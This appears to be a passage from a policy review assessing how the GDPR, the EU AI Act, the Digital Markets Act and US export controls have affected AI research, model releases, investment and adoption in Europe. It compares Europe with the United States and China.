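Medical devices are a good place to look for early effects of the EU AI Act because many AI devices fall into its high-risk category and regulators keep records of the products they approve. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined approvals, patent filings and venture capital for AI in healthcare over six years spanning the Act's announcement. It found no sustained, statistically significant change in most of the data, and no significant change in the number of devices approved in the EU.

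The exception was the OECD data, in which the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed. This is weak evidence that the law had an effect, because the difference could have other causes, such as the size of American venture funds.

The EU's stricter rules for medical devices in general, which could easily have reduced approvals, began to apply in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act. If approvals had fallen, it would have been very hard to tell which law was responsible. They did not fall significantly, which is mildly reassuring about both.

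The evidence is less reassuring about the long run. Companies spend years developing and testing a device, so most of those approved soon after the announcement were already well advanced, and their makers had good reason to finish them. A company's decision in 2021 not to start a new project would not affect approvals for some time. Patents and funding should respond sooner, but both vary so much from year to year that a study of a single industry could miss a moderate fall.

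The study also measures only the reaction to the announcement, because the high-risk duties will not reach medical devices until August 2028. Most of any harm the AI Act does to this industry is therefore still to come. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026), the amended law relieved machinery makers, but not medical device makers, of having to comply with two sets of rules at once.

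### Research papers

The GDPR could slow academic research by making it harder to share personal data, especially between universities in different countries. It should matter much less to the many AI researchers who work on mathematical methods, games or public image collections. It will therefore probably affect the total number of papers less than it affects medical AI, where German hospital staff already report difficulty sharing data.

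Desmet counted AI papers from 2014 to 2020 in OpenAlex, a free database of academic work. The regression again gave a negative effect that was not statistically significant. In the synthetic control, the EU published 1.6 fewer AI papers per million people each year after the GDPR than it otherwise would have, or about 700 fewer a year across the bloc. Desmet calls this result significant, but a placebo test with only nine comparison countries cannot give a p-value below 10%, so the evidence is weaker than "significant" implies.

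The EU as a whole showed no visible loss of papers with more than 100 citations, so any papers the GDPR prevented were probably not the most influential ones. But when Desmet split the EU into two groups by an innovation index, the higher-scoring group fell behind its synthetic control in highly cited papers.

The GDPR also created new research subjects, such as how to explain an algorithm's decision in a way that satisfies the law. Papers on these subjects add to the number of AI papers without necessarily making AI more capable, so that number could stay level while research on new models declined.

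Yoon and colleagues ran the only other test, repeating their analysis with AI papers and finding results consistent with those for patents. Their study is stronger than the thesis in some ways, with 48 countries and 20 years of data. But its result for papers has the same weakness as its result for patents, because both depend on an effect that starts in 2011. Both studies suggest a small loss of papers, but neither is strong evidence that the GDPR caused it.

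### Models released with papers

The AI Act could also affect researchers by making it risky to release the models and code that accompany their papers. Major AI conferences encourage authors to release both so that others can check the results. Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that the law's research exemptions fit this practice badly.

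The first exemption covers AI that researchers develop and put into service solely for scientific research. The second covers research and testing before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Suppose a university team studying bias builds a model that predicts which job applicants will do well. The team could train and test the model in its own laboratory without following the AI Act. The difficulty starts when the team publishes a paper and uploads the model to a site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download it.

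Under the AI Act, supplying a model "in the course of a commercial activity" counts as making it available on the market, even if it is free. If a research team's upload meets that definition, the team could become the provider of a high-risk system. It would need a risk management system, detailed documentation and safeguards for as long as the model is in use, and could face a fine of up to €15 million for breaking the rules. Few university researchers have the money or legal knowledge to comply. The law can also apply to researchers outside Europe if people in the EU can use their models.

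The argument depends heavily on what "commercial activity" means. A university that shares a model for free and has no product to sell does not seem to be engaged in it, and the Commission says that the law does not apply to research before a system goes on the market. Wernick and Meding acknowledge that the term's meaning is unclear. Their argument is stronger for joint projects between universities and companies, where research is often hard to separate from product development. But a generous exemption could let a large company release a commercial model and call it research.

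This is a legal argument, not evidence that researchers have stopped releasing models. The high-risk duties don't apply yet. A researcher who worries about them can still publish the paper without the model, so a count of papers would miss the effect. Researchers could instead check whether the share of European AI papers released with a model or code falls after December 2027, relative to the share elsewhere.

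### What patents and papers miss

Patents and papers are poor measures of a country's ability to build frontier models. European AI patents nearly doubled on the figures above, yet the EU produced only a handful of large foundation models in 2024. Tomić and Dragičević note that patents measure invention, not success in bringing products to market. Patent counts also give a slightly better way to sort parcels the same weight as a method that every chatbot uses.

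The leading developers also reveal less than they used to. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. A patent requires a company to describe its invention in public, so a developer that wants to keep a training method secret has good reason not to apply for one.

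This secrecy could distort comparisons between countries. If American companies stop publishing their best work while European universities keep publishing theirs, Europe will appear to catch up in AI papers even as it falls further behind in models. Most of the studies here largely avoid this problem because their data end between 2019 and 2021, but they therefore offer little evidence about research since ChatGPT.

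Patents and papers are more informative about firms that use AI in ordinary industries. If a company sells inspection software to car plants, customers and rivals can examine it, so a patent may protect it better than secrecy would. Patent counts in fields such as manufacturing and healthcare could show whether rules slow this kind of work. But much of a firm's capability may come from another developer's model, which the firm can use only if that developer makes it available in Europe.

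## Delayed and withheld AI models

European firms that build products on American AI models depend on when, and whether, the developers release those models in Europe. The broadest count of delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. The paper covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares access in the EU and the UK with access in the United States.

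### One release in nine

The four companies delayed or withheld 11% of their releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. It attributes nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Its summary does not account for the remaining three.

The total of 68 seems to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26. A model missing from both would then count twice, so dividing 68 by 375 to get 18% would be misleading. If regulation caused the same share of cases in the EU as overall, it delayed or blocked about 9% of releases there.

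Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Its plan to train models on users' posts, which it paused for longer in the EU than in the UK, shows why it had more trouble with data protection law than most companies. A single company can also change the average a lot. For illustration, if Meta made a quarter of the 375 releases, the other three companies would have delayed or withheld only about 6% of theirs in the EU.

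Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text models. One would expect this from data protection law, because a face or a voice identifies a person and is hard to remove from a recording without ruining it. For example, according to a commentary in Fortune (2025), OpenAI's video generator Sora was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025, although OpenAI had launched it elsewhere in late 2024.

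Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests this was because developers had turned from research groups into commercial companies, with bigger legal teams and more to gain from selling everywhere. Regulators had also clarified how data protection law applies to language models. A change in which companies were releasing models could also have contributed, for instance if Meta made a smaller share of the recent releases.

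### How much Europe missed

Counting releases gives a minor variant of an old model the same weight as a new flagship, and a week's delay the same weight as a permanent refusal. GovAI therefore also looked at access to the top-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model. The EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic had not yet made the Claude 3 Opus web app available there.

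Developers in the EU could use Claude 3 Opus through its programming interface from the same day as Americans, even though the chatbot was not yet available there. The delay therefore affected consumers and office workers much more than firms that build on AI.

The study's 11% figure is a poor measure of how much the choice of models in Europe shrank. The study measures delays relative to the United States, so it misses any launch that a company postponed everywhere to satisfy European regulators. It also covers only American developers. Europeans could turn to models from Mistral or Chinese companies, which would soften the effect of a delay, but regulators sometimes restricted those too, as Italy did with DeepSeek's chatbot.

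Markeviciute writes in the *Euronews* article *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the rules are "stalling AI adoption", but the GovAI study counted releases and did not measure adoption. In the same article, John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, concludes more modestly that policymakers should take the risk of delays into account when they design and apply rules.

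### Whether companies blame the right cause

GovAI's researchers used public sources to judge the most likely main cause of each delay, and they call these judgements tentative. Public information about a launch often comes from the company itself, which may prefer to blame a law than admit to a problem such as a chip shortage. Admitting a shortage to customers is embarrassing, while complaining about EU rules puts pressure on legislators.

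The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) examined several such explanations and found some weak. In early October 2024, OpenAI launched ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in the UK but not in the EU. Press reports attributed this to the AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions. But that ban covers only workplaces and schools, and it did not apply until February 2025. On 22 October, OpenAI announced that it would release the feature across the EU.

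Meta's explanation for its delay is much easier to believe, because the Irish regulator had asked it to pause training. Data protection law also explains the wider pattern fairly well, since images and voices caused more trouble than text, and the company with the most personal data had the most delays.

Neither the AI Act nor the Digital Markets Act applies in the UK, and a model that works in English needs no further language support there, so these factors probably do not explain the British cases. Missing languages could still explain part of the gap between the EU's 11% and the UK's 7%. GovAI attributes the gap mainly to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the GDPR applies to training and running language models.

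Data protection law was probably the most common legal reason for delays, but the figure of 56 out of 68 is less certain. In some of those cases, the company may have cited the law when it was only one of several reasons, or when the product was not ready anyway.

### The AI Act

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act, or any law other than data protection law, had delayed a release. But the Act had little opportunity to cause delays. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so they covered only the last ten months of an eight-year dataset. Regulators could not enforce them until August 2026, after the dataset ends.

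The lack of delays in early 2026 is mildly reassuring because the duties already applied then, but companies could not yet be fined, so they had less reason to hold models back. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that GovAI's researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later. Releases since August have not settled whether it will. Markeviciute adds that the EU is reviewing its copyright rules, including those in the AI Act, and that a rigid outcome could make the best models harder to get in Europe.

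### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Some of the best-known European delays are unrelated to rules on AI ethics or safety. In 2024, Apple held back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that puts special duties on a few very large platforms. Apple was reportedly concerned that the law's interoperability duty could force it to open its devices to rival companies' products.

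Taylor Wessing found the connection between that duty and the delay unclear. Apple also has a strong interest in making this argument, because complying would mean losing some control over its devices. If iPhone owners blame the EU for missing features, the law becomes harder to defend. Apple's concern may still be valid, because opening an operating system to other companies can create security problems.

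GovAI's count does not include Apple, so these delays come on top of the 11%. Their effect on a country's AI capability is probably small. Someone whose iPhone lacks Apple's writing assistant can install a chatbot from another company, and a European developer that gains access to the iPhone's functions may benefit from the DMA. The DMA could become more important for AI, however. *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), from the think tank CFG, describes it as an emerging "backdoor" for governing AI through competition law.

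### What late access costs

The cost of a delay depends on what people can use in the meantime. Suppose 10% of a firm's staff would use a new model, and that it would make them 2% more productive than the model they already have (both numbers are invented). A wait of 71 days would then cost the firm

$$0.10 \times 0.02 \times \frac{71}{365} \approx 0.04\%$$

of a year's output. If the staff had no other model, the 2% would have to be replaced by the whole benefit of using AI, which could be many times larger.

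Italy came close to that second case in 2023. On 20 March, OpenAI discovered a security flaw that had let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. The Italian data protection authority then found that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. It ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, with a possible fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales. OpenAI blocked Italian users on 31 March and let them back in on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

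Italians had few alternatives to ChatGPT while it was banned. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU on 13 July 2023 and Anthropic's Claude in May 2024. Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, but the ban did more harm because other American chatbots had not yet come to Europe.

### Programmers during the Italian ban

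The ban came without warning and affected one country, which makes it an unusually good natural experiment. Three papers use it to study programmers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. All three compare Italian developers with those in nearby countries, using difference-in-differences.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
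| Developers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period of the ban studied | First five business days | First four business days | All four weeks |
| Main result | Releases by some developers fell by about 50% for two days | No significant change in overall output | Output fell by 6.4% |
| Less experienced developers | Not the main focus | Activity rose by about 10% at first | Output fell by 15.2% |

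*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reports in its abstract that Italian developers' output fell by "around 50%" after Italy banned ChatGPT. This figure covers only software releases, which are finished versions that other people can download, by developers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On a typical day, 2.4% of these developers published a release, and the ban lowered this share by 1.2 percentage points for two business days. Their total activity did not change significantly, and developers without an affiliation showed no significant change on any measure.

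A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They found no significant effect on overall output, but Italian developers did close fewer issues, which are reported bugs and other small tasks. The daily chance that a developer closed one fell by almost a third from its normal level of about 1.4%.

Less experienced developers became more active during the ban, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing these developers down. They cite a study in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. The chatbot may also have been a distraction. The increase in activity was only marginally significant on some measures, and it shrank after two days.

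Bonabi and colleagues found nearly the opposite. The total number of new projects, changes to code and proposed changes fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban. Among novices, the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, output fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced developers' output did not change significantly. Developers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though this result was only marginally significant.

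The ban may not account for all of the 6.4% fall. Italian output had already fallen slightly relative to France and Portugal during the eight-week baseline, although none of the weekly differences was significant. Measured against the last four weeks of the baseline, the weekly estimates imply a fall of about 4%.

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the length of the studies, since four days may be too short for harm to software projects to show. But they estimate a fall of 7.9% in the first week, which includes the four days when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. The choice of comparison countries and the way each team measured output may matter more. Kreitmeir and Raschky mostly recorded whether a developer did anything on a given day, so someone who made five changes instead of ten would look the same. However, they report similar results with counts, so the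 conflict remains unresolved.

Workarounds probably reduced the effect in both studies. In the 2023 paper, Google searches in Italy for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day of the ban and were 21 points higher on average over that week. Use of a hard-to-block version of Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9%. Many employers forbid such tools on office computers, so people working from home could get around the ban more easily.

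Italy's ChatGPT ban is an imperfect guide to the effects of delayed releases. Italians lost a tool they already used, which disrupts work more than never having had it, but the ban lasted only four weeks. ChatGPT was also only four months old when the ban began. Programmers depend on AI far more now, so a similar ban would probably cause a larger loss than the few per cent that the largest study found.

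### Investors during the ban

Investors seem to have reacted much more strongly than programmers. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) scored Italian listed companies by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could do or speed up, and matched them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the shares of more exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than those of less exposed ones, and small and young companies were affected most.

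Four weeks without a chatbot cannot explain a loss of that size. If a company's shares are worth 15 times its yearly profit, then losing all its profit for four weeks, a thirteenth of a year, would reduce its value by about 0.5%. Either investors expected lasting damage, perhaps from further restrictions on AI in Italy, or something other than the ban pushed the shares down.

The shares did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors remained worried about future rules. That is possible, but an unrelated problem among Italian technology and service companies would produce the same pattern. The researchers also tested whether exposed companies simply react more to bad news about Italy. They found no similar fall after the credit rating agency Moody's issued a warning in August 2022, but this one test leaves many other explanations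 open.

The ban did not significantly change the value of the Italian stock market as a whole. *Boardwalk Empire* (2024), a paper on the economics of generative AI, cites the same researchers for a market-wide loss of about 2.5%. That number seems to come from an earlier draft, and the October 2023 version no longer supports it.

The version in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on financial analysts instead, and its abstract does not mention the 9%. Analysts based in Italy published fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who followed the same companies. Forecasts also became less accurate. Comparing analysts is more convincing than comparing share prices, because bad news about a company would reach both groups.

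### Late access and the ability to build models

None of these studies measures whether a country can develop its own models. Bard reached the EU months late, which kept European companies from using the chatbot in the meantime but did not reduce what their engineers knew about training models.

Access to AI models can affect AI development in two ways. Engineers now use AI to write code and run experiments, so those without the best tools will work more slowly. Some companies also build new models by adapting other companies' released models, and they lose a starting point if a developer withholds such a model from Europe.

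The legal uncertainty behind a delay may matter more for European developers than the delay itself. An American company that is unsure about the GDPR can launch at home, earn money there and enter Europe once the rules are clearer. Mistral's home market is the EU, so it faces the same uncertainty from the start. GovAI's count does not measure this disadvantage, because a list of releases omits models that European companies decide not to build.

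### American restrictions in 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to two leading models more abruptly than any European regulator had. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and within days the Commerce Department ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from both. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that Anthropic called the order disproportionate and switched the models off worldwide. Checking every user's citizenship would presumably have been impractical.

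Accounts differ on why the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Chow (2026) writes in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways to get around the models' safeguards. But Zafar (2026) writes in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the government never explained the order to Anthropic, and that the restrictions followed a Pentagon decision to flag the company as a supply chain risk.

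*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls and that users began to regain access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Few companies can have come to rely on models that were three days old, so the direct damage was probably small. A similar order against a model that European hospitals or banks had used for a year would be far more disruptive.

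European law played no part in this. British firms lost access just as EU firms did, and a country with no AI rules would have lost it too. American users also lost the models, so a study that measures delays relative to the United States, as GovAI's does, could record no delay for Europe.

Developers also choose to release some models only to selected organisations. By May 2026, they had done this with several models, including GPT 5.5 Cyber, GPT Rosalind and an earlier version of Claude Mythos. GovAI's finding that no public release was late in early 2026 does not cover these "trusted-access programs". A European company could therefore have had prompt access to every public model but no access to some of the most capable models.

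GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access to AI models more than regulation does. The evidence is one order that lasted less than three weeks and a handful of restricted models, whereas GovAI links dozens of earlier delays to regulation. But those delays mostly affected models that were not the best available, and they had stopped by 2026.

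## Why the United States, China and Europe differ

How far the United States leads in AI depends on the measure. In 2025, it produced less than twice as many notable models as China but attracted 23 times as much private investment, and a larger share of people used AI in France than in the United States. The table uses Stanford HAI figures and shows the United Kingdom separately from the EU's two largest economies.

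| 2025 | United States | China | United Kingdom | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models | 50 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Private AI investment | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $5.9 billion | $4.4 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Newly funded AI companies | 1,953 | 161 | 172 | 84 | 92 |
| People who use AI | 28% | Outside the top 30 | 39% | 44% | 29% |

### The size of the gaps

Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, for reasons such as advancing the state of the art or attracting many citations. It counts a model towards a country if at least one of the model's authors works at an institution there. Stanford HAI's web summary *Research and Development* (2026) gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models instead of 50 and 30, probably because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list, but the ratio is almost the same. The British count of one looks low, since Google produced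 12 notable models and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London.

America's lead in computing power is much larger than its lead in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* reports a somewhat wider gap, with American capacity nine times China's and 17 times the EU's. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have around 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026. The world already had 29.6 gigawatts a year earlier, so Europe's share will probably be below 7%.

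Europe does far better at using AI. Norway, Ireland, France and Spain rank third to sixth in the world, behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, while the United States ranks 24th. All four European countries apply the GDPR, so a strict data protection law evidently does not stop ordinary people from using AI.

Businesses are harder to compare. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 91% of European respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one function, against 90% in North America and 88% in Greater China. But 何 reports that 25% of EU firms used AI in 2026, which was up from 5% in 2021 but only half of the EU's target. McKinsey's respondents probably work for larger organisations than the typical EU firm, so its survey is more useful for comparing regions than for estimating how many firms use AI.

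### Whether the gaps came before the rules

Most of the gap between Europe and the United States in digital industries existed before the European rules took effect. If the rules had caused the gap, it should have opened or widened afterward. Tomić and Dragičević find that European companies in software and related services spent 15% to 18% as much on research as American ones throughout 2010–2022. The ratio did not shift in 2018, when the GDPR took effect.

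The evidence on total research spending is less favorable to the rules. Tomić and Dragičević report that the gap between the EU and the United States grew from 0.82% of GDP in 2005 to 1.40% in 2023. Their own averages contradict their claim that the gap widened steadily and did not grow faster when any of the rules were introduced.

| Years | EU research spending, share of GDP | US research spending, share of GDP | Gap, percentage points |
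|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | 1.98% | 2.78% | 0.80 |
| 2018–2020 | 2.13% | 3.21% | 1.08 |
| 2021–2023 | 2.22% | 3.55% | 1.33 |

The gap was no wider in 2015–2017 than in 2005, so practically all of the widening came afterwards. It grew because American spending rose three times as much as European spending, which also kept rising. The timing is consistent with serious damage from the GDPR, but these figures cover all research, including drugs and car engines. If the GDPR had been responsible, Europe should have lost the most ground in digital industries, where the ratio stayed flat.

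The gap in AI investment has grown more recently and much faster. Private AI investment rose by 160% in the United States in 2025, 32% in China and 7% in Europe. These growth rates imply that the United States attracted five to six times as much as Europe in 2024 and almost 14 times as much in 2025. The EU's first duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, can hardly explain the change. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round, about twice what all of Europe's AI companies raised that year.

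Differences between US states also suggest that investors don't simply avoid strict rules. California has some of the country's strictest privacy and AI laws, and its companies received $218 billion, over three quarters of the national total. Colorado came second with $19 billion, a year after it passed the accountability law that business groups blamed for an exodus. A few very large deals probably account for much of Colorado's total, and California was the centre of the industry long before it regulated AI. Investors evidently care more about where the leading companies are than about differences between state laws.

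Those companies are mostly old. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold about 71% of the world's AI computing power. Meta, the youngest, was founded in 2004. Europe lacked companies of this size well before it adopted the GDPR, though data protection law might have made it harder to catch up.

### Splitting up the research gap

Tomić and Dragičević also tried to calculate how much of the gap in research spending each possible cause explains. They applied the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a method economists developed to study wage gaps, to data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023.

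The method begins with a regression that estimates how strongly each factor goes with research spending across all the countries. It then multiplies that estimate by the difference between the United States and the EU. For a factor $k$,

$$\text{share of gap} = \frac{\beta_k \times (\text{US average of } k - \text{EU average of } k)}{\text{US research spending} - \text{EU research spending}}$$

where $\beta_k$ is the regression estimate. Suppose that each extra percentage point of high-tech industry goes with 0.04 points more research spending, and that the American economy has 12 points more high-tech industry (both numbers are invented). Industry composition would then account for 0.48 points. If the whole gap were one point, its share would be 48%.

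| Factor | Share of gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capital-market fragmentation | 51% | 43% to 59% |
| Industry composition | 48% | 40% to 57% |
| Public research spending | 34% | 26% to 42% |
| Venture capital depth | 12% | 6% to 18% |
| Market size and integration | 8% | 2% to 14% |
| Regulatory stringency | 1.7% | −4% to 10% |

Regulatory stringency has no statistically significant effect here or in any of the four alternative versions that Tomić and Dragičević tried. Its share never exceeded 40% in 2,000 repetitions on resampled data.

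The shares add up to 155%, which Tomić and Dragičević attribute to overlap between the factors. For example, countries with deep venture capital markets also tend to have more high-tech industry, so the two effects are hard to separate. Together, the six factors predict a gap about one and a half times as large as the real one, and something outside the model must offset the excess. It would therefore be wrong to say that fragmented capital markets cause half of Europe's problem. If the shares were scaled down to total 100%, regulation would account for about 1%.

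The result for regulation has a more serious weakness because its measure of stringency does not include data protection or AI rules. Tomić and Dragičević used the OECD's index of product market regulation, which covers matters such as licences, state ownership and barriers to new competitors across the whole economy. A country could adopt the GDPR and the AI Act without its score changing much.

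The estimate implies that countries with stricter product rules spent very slightly more on research, other things being equal. Assuming the share was calculated in the usual way, stringency can explain part of America's lead only if the United States scored as stricter than the EU. An index with that ranking cannot be measuring the rules that Draghi and the technology companies complain about.

Some of the other shares are doubtful too. Public research spending is part of total research spending, so it explains part of the gap by definition. The intervals also look too narrow, because those for venture capital depth and market size exclude zero even though neither factor is statistically significant by the usual standard. If the GDPR drove away venture investors, the method would attribute that loss to venture capital rather than to regulation.

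The decomposition is reasonable evidence that industry structure and capital markets matter a great deal for research in general. It provides almost no evidence of how much the GDPR or the AI Act has held back European AI, so the 1.7% figure should not be used in that debate.

### Capital, chips and electricity

Venture capital figures support the emphasis on capital more directly. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), American venture capital totalled €1.33 trillion between 2020 and 2025, with 34% going to AI, while Europe's totalled €252 billion, with 18% going to AI. American AI therefore received about €452 billion and European AI about €45 billion, a tenfold gap.

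A law aimed at AI should mainly reduce the share of venture capital that goes to AI. If Europe had also put 34% of its venture capital into AI, the total would have been €86 billion, still less than a fifth of the American figure. Most of the gap therefore comes from the small size of Europe's venture market, which affects every industry. The GDPR might have made that market somewhat smaller, but nowhere near five times smaller.

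European investors are particularly scarce in large AI funding rounds. EU investors provide most of the funding in early rounds below €10 million but only 26% in AI deals above €25 million. Large European companies could fill some of the gap, but they supply 15% of the venture capital that goes into AI, compared with 25% of all venture capital invested in the EU.

Frontier AI needs this kind of large investment. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, used 200,000 AI chips and that its hardware cost $7 billion. That is more than all the private money British AI companies raised that year. The cost of the leading systems has doubled every year, so a region with little capital falls further behind even if its rules stay the same.

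Experts consulted by the EU reached a similar conclusion. In April 2026, the European Commission's AI Office held the first meeting of a forum on frontier AI, whose members include developers, investors, academics and officials. The Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the views of more than 100 experts, who described computing infrastructure and the energy to power it as the most urgent priorities for the next two years. They also wanted more capital for growing companies, legal certainty about training data under copyright and data protection law, and better ways to attract and keep skilled people.

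This is a list of opinions, and the Commission has not adopted it as its position. The AI Office enforces part of the AI Act, so some experts may have been reluctant to criticise the law in front of it. Still, developers and investors had a strong incentive to complain about rules that were holding them back, and they cited a lack of legal certainty as one of several barriers.

The location of Europe's existing data centres suggests that the experts were right about energy. Most of its AI computing power is in the Nordic countries, which apply the GDPR as their neighbours do but have cheap and plentiful electricity. Europe 2031 forecasts that France will have the largest share by 2031, at 37%, compared with 9% for Germany. France's data protection law is no lighter than Germany's, but France has a large supply of nuclear power.

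By a rough calculation, data protection law could explain only a little of the gap in computing power between the United States and the EU. Demirer and colleagues estimated that the GDPR reduced EU firms' use of cloud computing by about 14%. If it reduced the EU's AI computing power by the same proportion, America's lead without the law would be about 15 to one instead of 17 to one.

A shortage of skilled people probably doesn't explain why the gap has widened recently. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the latest year. American AI investment still more than doubled that year.

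### China's rules and its models

China is the hardest country to reconcile with the claim that strict rules leave a country behind. Its regulators assess public chatbots before launch, a step that neither the EU nor the United States generally requires, yet its developers are much closer to the American frontier than Europe's are.

The pre-launch tests concern what a model will say. Under a technical standard published in 2024, a provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering risks such as discrimination and threats to state power. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer, so a company cannot pass by making a chatbot that avoids every political subject.

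The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Registration therefore did not close the market, but the count does not show how long companies waited, how many gave up or what they had to remove from their models.

China also has a personal data law, in force since November 2021, that resembles the GDPR. Fines can reach 5% of a company's yearly turnover, compared with 4% in the EU. The law lets companies make reasonable use of information that people have already made public, but it lacks the general "legitimate interest" ground that Meta relied on in Europe. On paper, some AI training is therefore harder to justify in China than in the EU.

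Economists have studied this law far less than the GDPR, and its effect would be difficult to isolate. Around the same time, the Chinese government stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. Pandemic lockdowns and a property slump followed. Private AI investment in China had peaked at $16 billion in 2018, three years before the data law. It had reached only $5 billion in 2025 when Science|Business reported the figures that autumn. Any of these events, or growing tension with the United States, could have contributed to the fall.

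Chinese models have nevertheless kept close to American ones. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* reports that DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. Fudan University identifies the two models in the March 2026 comparison as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. The comparison comes from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one.

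A 2.7% lead is hard to interpret, because Arena's scores have no natural zero. If the best models score around 1,500, the lead is about 40 points. On the scale that such rankings normally use, the chance that a person prefers the higher-rated model is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-40/400}} \approx 0.56$$

People would therefore choose the American model about 56% of the time. That is a small lead in ordinary conversation, though the gap could be larger in long programming or research tasks. The figure is nine months old, and Anthropic has released newer models since.

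China's exemption for research helps explain how it has both strict rules and strong models. A laboratory can train and test models without passing the content tests, which apply only to public services. The GDPR, by contrast, applies as soon as a developer collects personal data. China's experience is therefore good evidence that a country can control what chatbots say and still build excellent models. It is weaker evidence about the effects of restricting training data, because those effects depend largely on how strictly Chinese regulators enforce the data law against developers.

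### State money and state data

Supporters of the claim can reply that China's rules do slow its companies, but that the government compensates with money and data. Chinese government guidance funds, which invest for both profit and policy goals, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investors put in $131.8 billion between 2013 and 2025. In March 2025, China announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies.

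Even with this money, China has spent much less than the United States. If all $184 billion had arrived in the last ten years of that period, it would average about $18 billion a year. With the $12.4 billion of private investment in 2025, the total is roughly $31 billion, or about a ninth of American private investment. State support could offset the cost of the rules, but it cannot explain why Chinese models are so close to American ones.

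*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) provides the best evidence on data. It studies Chinese facial recognition companies, which often gain access to surveillance video when they work for the police. The paper uses a triple difference to compare companies hired by police agencies that had many cameras with companies whose contracts gave access to less video. The companies with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software, as well as more software for the government.

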